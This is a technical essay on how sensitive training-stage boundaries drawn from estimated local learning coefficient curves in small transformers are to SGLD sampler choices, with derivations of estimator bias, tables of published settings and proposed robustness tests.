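# How robust are training stages drawn from estimated learning-coefficient curves?

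## What the learning coefficient measures and how it was used to mark stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes how a neural network's loss behaves near a particular setting of its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers have estimated the LLC at many points in a training run, plotted the estimates as a curve, and used the flat parts of the curve to divide the run into stages.

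A network's weights are a long list of numbers, $w$. The loss $\ell(w)$ measures how badly the network predicts with those weights, averaged over data, and training changes $w$ in small steps to reduce the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one training step. Near a checkpoint, some changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, others raise it slowly, and some have no effect. For instance, if a network uses only the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The more the weights can change at a point without affecting the loss, the more degenerate the loss is there. A lower local learning coefficient (LLC) means more degeneracy.

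### Counting directions by volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the quantity through volume. Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss and a small ball around it. Choose a tolerance $\delta$, and let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

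$$V(\delta) \approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\delta)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The integer $m$, the multiplicity, equals 1 in simple cases, and then the logarithm drops out.

For a model with one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the weights within tolerance $\delta$ run from $-\delta^{1/2}$ to $\delta^{1/2}$. The length of this interval scales as $\delta^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the interval runs from $-\delta^{1/4}$ to $\delta^{1/4}$, and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the quadratic interval by a factor of 100 and the quartic interval by a factor of 10. A weight with no effect on the loss adds 0 to the LLC, because its interval does not shrink as the tolerance falls.

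When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the LLCs of the terms add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$, whose LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, compared with 3/2 for three quadratic terms. If the loss had a separate quadratic term for each of a network's $d$ weights, the LLC would be $d/2$. The LLC does not measure curvature, since multiplying $w^2$ by a thousand makes the valley much steeper but leaves its LLC at 1/2.

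### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random around the checkpoint and record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big].$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ data points, and the average runs over weights drawn from a localized posterior,

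$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

This distribution favours weights with low loss that lie close to $w^*$. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly it favours low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours weights near the checkpoint.

If the volume law holds with $m = 1$ and we ignore the pull, the excess loss $\delta$ has a density proportional to $\delta^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\delta}$, whose mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by the factor $n\beta$ in front therefore gives $\lambda$ (own calculation).

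The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that starts at the checkpoint and takes noisy gradient steps. For the posterior above, the update is

$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w^*-w_t)\Big] + \mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a small batch of data and the step size $\epsilon$ controls both the length of the move and the variance of the noise. The update printed by Hoogland and colleagues has the opposite sign on both terms in the bracket and $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$. The sign must be a misprint, since a sampler that followed it would climb the loss and run away from the checkpoint. The halved $\gamma$ turns up again in their tuning guide, so anyone who copies their value of $\gamma$ should check the convention in the code. One run of the sampler is a chain, each recorded position is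 a draw, and the early positions that the researcher throws away are the burn-in.

The estimate and the LLC are different quantities, and the gap matters for everything that follows. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact value of the estimate for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

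$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

A steep direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate, which matches the definition, and a very shallow one adds almost nothing. A quadratic direction with curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ adds 1/4, the same value that the definition gives a quartic direction. So the estimate depends on curvature, and how shallow a direction must be before it adds little depends on two numbers that the researcher chose.

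The theory behind the estimator also relies on a conjecture by Lau and colleagues that the exponent governing the localized posterior equals the true LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. Their best evidence comes from deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are known exactly. The estimates matched the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For an image classifier, whose true LLC is unknown, they compare estimates only with one another.

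Another difficulty is specific to curves over training. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a network halfway through training is normally not at one. Where the loss has gradient $g$ and no curvature, the sampler drifts downhill to losses lower than the one it started from. Cai (2026) derives the resulting estimate in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. In the present notation, it is $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. This value depends on the localization and is negative, whereas an LLC is always positive. Cai therefore calls the value at such a checkpoint a finite-scale response rather than an LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure would not be expected to work far from a minimum. They nevertheless report stable estimates throughout training once the localization is strong enough, and leave the explanation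 open.

### The two models

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens and use attention heads to move information between positions. One, a language model, has two layers with eight heads each, no other processing layers, and about 3.4 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public corpus, with a vocabulary reduced to 5,000 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. They chose this architecture because earlier interpretability work had described what its heads learn to do, so they could compare their results with it. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) later applied a version of the LLC to individual heads in the same models.

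The regression model is much smaller, with 51,717 parameters. It also has two layers, each with four attention heads and the usual feed-forward layer. Its data are synthetic. Each sequence uses a newly drawn linear rule in four dimensions and contains up to eight inputs with noisy outputs. The model predicts each output from the earlier pairs, and its loss is the mean squared error. The weights stay fixed while it processes a sequence, so it can only do well by inferring the rule from the context, which is called in-context learning. Training lasted 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, with a learning rate that rose over the first half and fell over the second.

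### Why look for plateaus

The reason for putting boundaries where the LLC curve goes flat comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. Watanabe's free energy formula describes how that probability divides among regions of weight space. For a region around a minimum $w^*$,

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n,$$

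and the region with the lowest $F_n$ holds most of the probability. With few data the logarithmic term counts for a lot, and a region with a poor loss but a low LLC can win. The loss term grows faster, so a region with lower loss and higher LLC takes over eventually. The probability then shifts quite suddenly, near the sample size at which the difference in $n\ell_n$ equals the difference in $\lambda\log n$.

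Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Its weights settle into regular polygons. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples, and sampling from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700. When they trained the same network by ordinary gradient descent, the loss plateaued at values corresponding to polygons of this kind, and each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that transitions seen in training have an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two configurations.

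Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to transformers. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, separated by brief moments in which the network sits near one minimum. A plateau in the LLC curve marks such a moment, so they place a boundary there and treat the rise or fall between two plateaus as a stage. In the small navigation task of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the phases are instead the plateaus themselves, which are long stretches of steady behaviour with quick transitions between them.

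Applying this Bayesian account to training is an analogy, because gradient descent follows a single path through weight space and does not maintain a posterior. Chen and colleagues say outright that Bayesian transitions and transitions in training need not be related. Their clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared when they trained with gradient descent.

The transformers raise a second problem for the Bayesian account, which explains a rise in the LLC when a lower loss offsets it. In three of the ten stages below, the estimated LLC and the loss both fall. A region where both are lower has lower free energy at every sample size (to the accuracy of the two terms above), so a Bayesian learner should never have favoured the earlier region. Hoogland and colleagues recognise the problem and call a full account of these stages an open question. The analogy is a fair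 reason to look at plateaus, but a much weaker reason to believe in any particular one.

### The stages they found

The division gave five stages for each model. Changes are net, measured from the start of each stage to its end. The last column gives this report's own classification of each boundary, based on the signs of the changes on either side. The curve changes direction at a turning point, while at a near-plateau it nearly levels off and then continues in the same direction.

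Language model:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | near-plateau |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | turning point |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | turning point |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | near-plateau |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of run |

Regression model:

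| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | near-plateau |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | turning point |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | near-plateau |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | turning point |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of run |

They interpret the language model's stages as first learning which tokens tend to follow which, then learning common short phrases. In LM3 and LM4, on this interpretation, the model forms the circuit that lets it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They interpret the regression model as first making predictions without using the context, then developing in-context learning in LR2, and later getting worse on unusually large inputs. They found no significant change corresponding to LM5 or LR5.

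The estimated learning coefficient changes much more in some stages than in others. It rises by 149 in LR2 but falls by only 1.57 in LM3, after a climb of nearly 49. Two of the language model's four boundaries exist only because of that small dip. At half of the eight boundaries, the curve nearly levels off but doesn't turn. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary helps make one of these near-plateaus, at the end of LM1, stand out.

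### Level, shape and boundaries

A researcher makes many choices to turn saved checkpoints into the rows of these tables. The first group is the step size, the localization strength, the inverse temperature, the number of chains and draws, and the length of the burn-in. The second is the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis along which to take the slope, and how small a slope must be to count as flat. Hoogland and colleagues say the stage boundaries are sensitive to the choices in the second group. They also tuned the sampler at individual checkpoints, but they do not report repeating the whole division into stages with other step sizes or localization strengths.

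Whether a different choice would matter depends on what the curve is used for. Nobody knows the true LLC of these transformers, so it is currently impossible to check whether an estimate of 100 means that the LLC is 100. Marking stages may not require that accuracy. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the slopes and stage boundaries don't change. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the turning points don't move, but the slopes are multiplied by that factor, so a fixed threshold for flatness may change which near-plateaus are included.

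An error that changes during training moves the stage boundaries. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the training step, $f(s)$ the curve without error, and $b(s)$ the error. The measured curve turns where $f' + b' = 0$, which shifts a turning point by roughly $-b'/f''$ (own calculation). This shift is small for a sharp peak but can be large for a broad one. The slope term that Cai derived is an error of this kind, since the gradient changes during training. Small stages are the most vulnerable to such errors. For example, an error that grew by 1.6 units between steps 6,500 and 8,500 would cancel the whole net fall of LM3 and could remove both of its turning points.

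Even when a curve has the right shape, researchers must still decide where to place the stage boundaries. The regression model's LLC estimate is falling both before and after the boundary at step 126,000. Whether this counts as one stage or two depends on how flat the researcher requires a plateau to be.

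## Choosing the step size

The step size $\epsilon$ affects how far each SGLD update moves the weights. When $\epsilon$ is too large, the sampler overshoots, and the losses along the chain are too high or grow without limit. When $\epsilon$ is too small, the chain ends before the weights have spread out around the checkpoint, so the estimate is too low. Researchers look for a range in between where the estimate barely depends on $\epsilon$.

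### What a running trace shows

Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate, computed from the draws so far, while the chain runs. The chain starts at the checkpoint, so a healthy trace starts near zero, then rises and levels off. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the trace rises sharply, and the software may return NaN ("not a number"). If $\epsilon$ is too small, the trace is still climbing when the chain stops. Hoogland and colleagues also show a trace that sinks below zero, which happens when the localization is too weak.

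The losses of individual draws level off sooner than the running estimate, which averages in the low losses from the start of the chain. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used plots of these losses to choose a burn-in for transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They then compared the mean of the last half of the remaining draws with the mean of the first tenth. The two differed by less than 1% of the overall mean at 16 of 25 checkpoints, and by less than 2% at 22. The exceptions also looked unsettled to the eye. Most of the chains fell far outside the accepted range of the Geweke diagnostic, a standard convergence test, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded it because it reacts to very small trends.

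A drift of 2% hardly matters for comparing two models whose LLCs are far apart. On an estimate of 100, though, it amounts to 2 units, more than the net fall of 1.57 in stage LM3. The drift would affect a stage boundary if it differed between neighbouring checkpoints.

Traces are useful for spotting chains that diverge or have not yet converged, but a large step size can also make a chain settle quickly on the wrong value, which a trace can't reveal.

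### How much a finite step inflates the estimate

Take a single direction in weight space, with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the checkpoint and $h$ is the curvature. If the sampler uses gradients from the full dataset, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon a}{2}\Big)w_t + \mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon), \qquad a = n\beta h+\gamma.$$

The variance $v$ of $w$ therefore changes according to $v_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon a/2)^2 v_t + \epsilon$. Setting $v_{t+1}=v_t$ gives the value at which it settles:

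$$v = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon a/4}.$$

The localized posterior has variance $1/a$, but the chain's variance is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\epsilon a/4)$. The excess loss is proportional to the variance, so the estimate is too high by the same factor. At $\epsilon a = 4$ the factor becomes infinite. Above that value, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the chain diverges. These figures, like the others in this subsection and the next, were calculated for this report.

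The table applies this to published settings.

| Model | $\epsilon$ | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Curvature at 10% inflation | Curvature at divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.001 | 21.7 | 100 | 12 | 180 |
| Regression model | 0.0003 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 18 | 200 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 0.00005 | 30 | 0.01 | 240 | 2,700 |

If the code halves $\gamma$, as the printed update of Hoogland and colleagues does, the language model's figures become 14 and 182.

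In the language model, a direction with curvature 88 has $\epsilon a = 2$. The factor $1-\epsilon a/2$ is then zero, so each new position is independent of the last. This direction contributes twice as much to the estimate as it should, even though its losses level off after one step and the trace looks ideal.

Real chains do somewhat worse than this formula predicts. Estimating the gradient from a small batch adds noise, which widens the spread further. The loss may also steepen faster than a quadratic away from the checkpoint, so a chain that is stable near the bottom becomes unstable further out. The standard convergence guarantees for SGLD limit how fast the gradient may grow. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them) violate those limits when they have two or more layers. No general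 theorem therefore guarantees that a small enough $\epsilon$ is safe, so researchers have to test their settings empirically.

In the same model, a chain's variance starts at zero and reaches a fraction of about $1-e^{-\epsilon a t}$ of its final value after $t$ steps, so a direction settles in a few multiples of $1/(\epsilon a)$ steps. Localization limits this time, because $a$ is at least $\gamma$ in any direction that doesn't curve downwards. In the language model, $1/(\epsilon a)$ is at most 10 steps, and the chains run for 200. In the regression model, it is at most 250 steps, and the burn-in is 1,000. Chains that are too short are therefore an unlikely source of error in either model, and inflation is the bigger concern.

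Carroll and colleagues have the opposite problem. Their localization is so weak that it barely speeds up the shallow directions. With their settings, $1/(\epsilon a)$ is about 6,600 steps for a direction of curvature 0.1, but their chains stop at 4,000.

### When the bias moves a boundary

To get the bias of a whole estimate, we add up the inflation over all directions. When $\epsilon a$ is small in every direction, the sum is approximately

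$$b \approx \frac{\epsilon\, n\beta}{8}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures, that is, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives. Very steep directions add more than this.

A constant trace would leave the boundaries where they are, but curvature changes as a network trains. For the language model, the formula gives a bias of 0.0027 per unit of trace. A change of about 580 in the trace, which is tiny per weight across 3.4 million weights, would shift the estimate by as much as the net fall in LM3. A fall of that size between steps 6,500 and 8,500 could create the dip, and a rise could hide a real one. Hoogland and colleagues don't report the trace for this model, so we can't yet tell whether either happened.

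In the regression model, the LLC estimate peaks at step 40,000, but the true peak may be somewhat later. The model's curvature starts to fall at around step 20,000, and the bias falls with it, which moves the estimated peak earlier. The size of the shift depends on how fast the trace falls near the peak, since each unit of trace adds 0.0025 units of bias.

### How researchers choose a value

As a rule of thumb, Hoogland and colleagues suggest making $\epsilon$ large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain, but not so large that it becomes unstable. To find such a value for the regression model, they ran a grid of settings and plotted the average loss along each chain for up to 4,000 steps. In the text they describe the grid as a test on final checkpoints, but the plot's caption gives step 27,000, in the middle of stage LR2. They then checked the chosen settings at some earlier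 checkpoints because, they say, settings that behave well at the end of training can diverge earlier. They don't show the results of this check.

The layout of their grid makes it harder to isolate the effect of the step size. They varied the combinations $\tilde\beta = \epsilon n\beta/2$ and $\tilde\gamma = \epsilon\gamma/4$ rather than $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ themselves. The published values of 66.7 and 13.3 are what $\tilde\beta = 0.01$ and $\tilde\gamma = 0.001$ become at $\epsilon = 0.0003$. If a researcher changes $\epsilon$ and keeps $\tilde\beta$ and $\tilde\gamma$ fixed, the product $\epsilon a$ and the inflation factor stay the same, but the posterior changes because $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ both fall as $\epsilon$ rises (own calculation). An estimate that stayed flat along this axis would therefore give no information about inflation. Testing the step size alone requires holding $n\beta$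 and $\gamma$ fixed.

Carroll and colleagues swept $\epsilon$ at several values of $n\beta$, for a selection of training runs and checkpoints, and plotted the estimate against $\epsilon$. The estimate is too low when $\epsilon$ is small and too high when it is large, so the curve should rise, flatten and rise again. From the settings that gave a flat stretch, they chose the largest $n\beta$ and then the largest $\epsilon$, because larger steps allow shorter chains. They used a single setting for all models and checkpoints to keep the comparison fair, and accepted that some checkpoints might not have converged.

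This method suits curves over training better than a single grid at one checkpoint. If every checkpoint tested lies on a flat stretch at the same $\epsilon$, the bias is small at all of them and can't differ much between them. However, the sweeps used 1,000 draws after 500 burn-in steps, while the final chains used 1,500 draws after 2,500. Longer chains give shallower directions time to contribute, so the final estimate at a given $\epsilon$ can differ from the sweep's. Carroll and colleagues were also comparing the LLCs of different solutions, and did not use the sweep to place stage boundaries.

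### Tests against known answers

A flat stretch shows that an estimate is stable, but the estimate could still be wrong. The comparison with known values in deep linear networks, which Lau and colleagues also made, is a stricter test. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) drew the number of layers and the layer widths at random, filled the matrices with random weights, and gave each matrix a reduced rank with probability one half. They then generated data from the network itself, so that its weights were an exact minimum. The SGLD estimates closely matched the theoretical values.

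Furman and Lau chose $\epsilon$ separately for each range of network sizes, so their result applies to well-tuned chains. The theoretical value they compared against is the lowest LLC among all the minima, which may be below the LLC of the minimum they sampled around. Close agreement with that value therefore doesn't rule out an estimate that is somewhat too low.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of move, then accepts or rejects it with probabilities that remove the error caused by a finite step. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two methods agreed for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. Both used a step size of 0.00001, so the comparison supports SGLD at that value but doesn't show at what step size SGLD starts to fail.

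MALA's acceptance rate can serve as a diagnostic. A rate close to 1 means that the correction rejects few moves and that uncorrected SGLD would be nearly as accurate. In the quadratic model, most rejections come from the steepest directions, which also have the most inflation (own calculation). A researcher could compute the rate at every checkpoint and look for parts of training where it drops. A drop would suggest that the bias is changing, even if all the traces looked normal.

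Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that varies the step size systematically. They compared five samplers on deep linear networks in four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%. They placed the chains at the most degenerate minima, where the theoretical value equals the exact LLC. On much smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 parameters, they also computed exact LLCs for less degenerate minima.

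The errors are presented as graphs rather than numbers. Every sampler reached an average error of zero at some step size. For ordinary SGLD, however, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. At smaller step sizes the chains remained stable but the estimates were inaccurate, so SGLD had no comfortable range where it was both accurate and stable.

Their comparison of the two kinds of minima matters more for stage boundaries. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the less degenerate minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and a larger step size mainly caused more numerical failures. So the error depends on degeneracy, which is what an LLC curve is supposed to track. If this pattern holds in transformers, SGLD would exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate checkpoints. The curve would keep its turning points as long as the estimate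 still rose and fell with the true LLC, but it might lose some near-plateaus.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often a sampler put two networks in the right order. This measure is more relevant to a curve than absolute error is. But the networks in a class differ greatly in depth and width, and their true LLCs are usually far apart, so ranking them correctly is much easier than detecting a dip of 1.57 between neighbouring checkpoints.

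### Samplers that adapt the step to each weight

Ordinary SGLD uses the same $\epsilon$ for every weight, so the steepest direction limits the step for all of them. Furman and Lau give an extreme example using a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant doesn't change the network's function or its LLC, but it changes the curvatures enormously. They varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates stayed the same only because they rescaled each layer's step by hand to match. With a single $\epsilon$, the steps would have had to be impractically small.

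RMSProp-SGLD makes such an adjustment automatically. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides $\epsilon$ by the square root of that average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. Adam-SGLD does the same and also averages the gradient itself over recent steps. Because of this division, a value of $\epsilon$ tuned for one sampler can't be reused for another.

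In the benchmark, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, and also ranked networks correctly over a wider range. The advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and less certain at 100,000. However, both samplers overestimate the LLC at the less degenerate minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain.

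They prefer RMSProp-SGLD to Adam-SGLD because its failures are easier to see. Above a certain step size, RMSProp-SGLD's estimates jump by orders of magnitude and exceed half the number of parameters, the largest value an LLC can have. Adam-SGLD's estimates get worse gradually, and the problem is hard to spot in its traces.

Their final experiment comes closest to testing the shape of a curve. They trained a four-layer attention-only transformer on the Pile, with the same vocabulary size and number of heads per layer as the two-layer language model. They estimated the LLC of one attention head throughout training, using step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. RMSProp-SGLD produced consistent curves over a wider range of these step sizes, while the curves from ordinary SGLD were not consistent. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned NaN, but SGLD could return plausible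 but wrong numbers.

The language model's stages come from ordinary SGLD with $\epsilon = 0.001$, which is inside this range, so the result is a reason for caution about those stages. It doesn't show that they are wrong, because it concerns a single head in a different network, and Hitchcock and Hoogland drew no stage boundaries on any of the curves.

Software is no longer an obstacle to switching samplers, since Hitchcock and Hoogland ran both methods on the transformer with devinterp, an open-source library for estimating LLCs. They still rank RMSProp-SGLD as the most effective of the five samplers in a revision of their paper that cites work from 2026.

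### Testing the boundaries themselves

Most of these tests check the level of an estimate at separate points. The curves for one attention head give evidence about the shape of a curve, as does an experiment by Furman and Lau in which the estimate rose each time a deep linear network moved to a solution of higher rank. That experiment demonstrates that an LLC curve can show known changes, but those changes were also visible in the training loss.

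To test the boundaries directly, a researcher can estimate the whole curve at $\epsilon$ and at $\epsilon/2$, with $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed and chains twice as long at the smaller step, and then apply the same plateau rule to both curves, with the same smoothing and the same limit on how small a slope must be to count as flat. To a first approximation, the bias is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the gap between the curves is half the bias of the curve at $\epsilon$. If the gap is constant over training, this error does not shift the boundaries. If it varies, the researcher can look for plateaus in the corrected curve $2\hat\lambda(\epsilon/2)-\hat\lambda(\epsilon)$, which cancels the leading part of the bias (own calculation). The correction also amplifies sampling noise, so detecting a small dip may require more chains.

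Estimating a second curve with chains twice as long takes a moderate amount of compute. Hoogland and colleagues needed up to 72 CPU-hours for a regression curve, so the second would take up to 144. Their main language-model curve took about 200 GPU-hours, but using fewer chains cut additional runs to about 2 hours each on a TPU, Google's AI chip. With that smaller number of chains, the second curve would take about 4 hours.

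## Choosing the localization strength and temperature

The localization strength $\gamma$ and the inverse temperature $n\beta$ determine how far a chain can move from the checkpoint. If $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can drift to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate may become negative. If $\gamma$ is too large, the chain can't move far along shallow directions, so the estimate mostly leaves them out. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that keeps the chain from escaping and the largest $\beta$ that the sampler can handle, up to $1/\log n$.

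Unlike the error from a step size that is too large, this problem remains even with better sampling. Changing $\gamma$ or $n\beta$ changes the distribution being sampled, so even a perfect sampler would give a different estimate.

### Chains that escape

Chen and colleagues got some negative estimates in their toy model, where the weights settle into polygons. They couldn't know in advance which polygons a training run would visit, so they used the same settings at every checkpoint ($\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 1$ and 500 steps). The negative estimates occurred at the most degenerate polygons, which also have high losses, because chains had dropped to another polygon with a lower loss. The estimates still ranked the polygons correctly by degeneracy.

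They then estimated each polygon separately, using $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten chains of 10,000 steps. They lowered the step size by hand until most chains stayed near their starting point, and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, whose LLC is 7, 9.0 for the hexagon, whose LLC is 8.5, and 9.9 for a variant of the pentagon whose LLC is also 8.5.

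The smaller steps probably worked by limiting how far the chains could travel. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the pull alone would let the weights spread along a completely flat direction with a standard deviation of about 3, while the vectors that form the polygons are 1 to 1.3 long. At the smallest step size, 0.0000005, a chain of 10,000 steps spreads by only about 0.07 (own calculation). The step size and chain length therefore kept the chains local, and $\gamma$ had almost no effect.

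Neither remedy suits a curve over training. If the step size differs between checkpoints, part of the difference between their estimates may come from the sampler. The 5% rule assumes the checkpoint is a minimum, but a network partway through training usually has parameters with lower loss nearby, so the rule could discard chains that are working normally.

### What strong localization hides

To see what a large $\gamma$ leaves out, take one direction with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The localized posterior in this direction is a normal distribution with variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$. The average excess loss is $h/2$ times this variance, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

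$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}=\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/n\beta}.$$

Our calculation agrees with the formula that Ji and colleagues published. A direction's contribution depends on $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ only through their ratio. When the curvature equals $\gamma/(n\beta)$, the direction adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. We call this curvature the cutoff, although contributions shrink gradually around it.

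The table gives the cutoff for several published settings and the contributions of directions with three different curvatures (own calculation). It includes a one-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues also trained.

| Model | $\gamma$ | $n\beta$ | Cutoff | Contribution at $h=0.1$ | At $h=1$ | At $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
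| One-layer model | 300 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Regression model | 13.3 | 66.7 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 0.01 | 30 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With these cutoffs, a direction with curvature 1 counts almost five times as much in the regression model as in the language model. If the code halves $\gamma$, the cutoffs are also halved and the factor falls to about three. Such a direction counts even less in the one-layer model, so the heights of the one-layer and two-layer curves aren't directly comparable.

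The last row holds only for chains much longer than those of Carroll and colleagues, which end before shallow directions settle. Averaged over the draws they kept, a direction with a curvature of about 0.14 makes half of its full contribution. That curvature is about 400 times the cutoff in the table (own calculation). In the shorter chains they used to choose their settings, the halfway point is at a curvature of about 0.46. So the chain length determines which directions they count, and $\gamma$ could be ten times larger with little effect. Using their settings with longer chains would count more directions.

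How much the choice of $\gamma$ matters depends on how many directions lie near the cutoff. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a study of networks that first memorize their training data and only later generalize, compares estimates for the same trained model with only the sampler settings changed. At each of several step sizes, the relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimate was log-linear. The quadratic formula gives a straight line against $\log\gamma$ if the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in $\gamma$ then hides the same number of directions (own calculation).

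A relationship like this has no flat stretch. Researchers can look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate barely changes, but the same search may not produce a value for $\gamma$. The paper concludes that LLC estimates are comparable only if the sampler settings are the same. Using the same settings is a sensible minimum for a curve over training, but it doesn't guarantee that the curve has the right shape.

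Without a flat stretch, choosing $\gamma$ requires an outside standard. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses SGLD to predict how removing a training example would change the loss, which can be checked by retraining without that example. The researchers first narrowed the settings by matching LLC estimates to the known values for a deep linear network, then compared the predictions with retraining results at many settings. The correlation changed smoothly across settings and was highest at an inverse temperature of 1,000 and $\gamma = 5{,}000$. There is no equally obvious standard for stage boundaries, and the best setting for predicting influence may not be the best one for identifying stages.

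### A stage that changes direction

The cutoff can change a curve's shape as well as its height. Suppose that during some stage of training, 100 directions flatten from a curvature of 10 to 1, while another 100 sharpen from 0.1 to 1. All 200 directions remain quadratic, so the LLC stays at 100 and the true curve is flat.

With the language model's cutoff of 4.6, the estimate falls from about 35 to 18, because the directions that sharpen contribute little to it and the flattening dominates. With the regression model's cutoff of 0.2, the estimate rises from about 66 to 83. The steep directions were contributing nearly 1/2 each and lose little by flattening, while the shallow ones gain a lot by sharpening. At a cutoff of 1, the two effects cancel and the estimate stays at 50 (own calculation).

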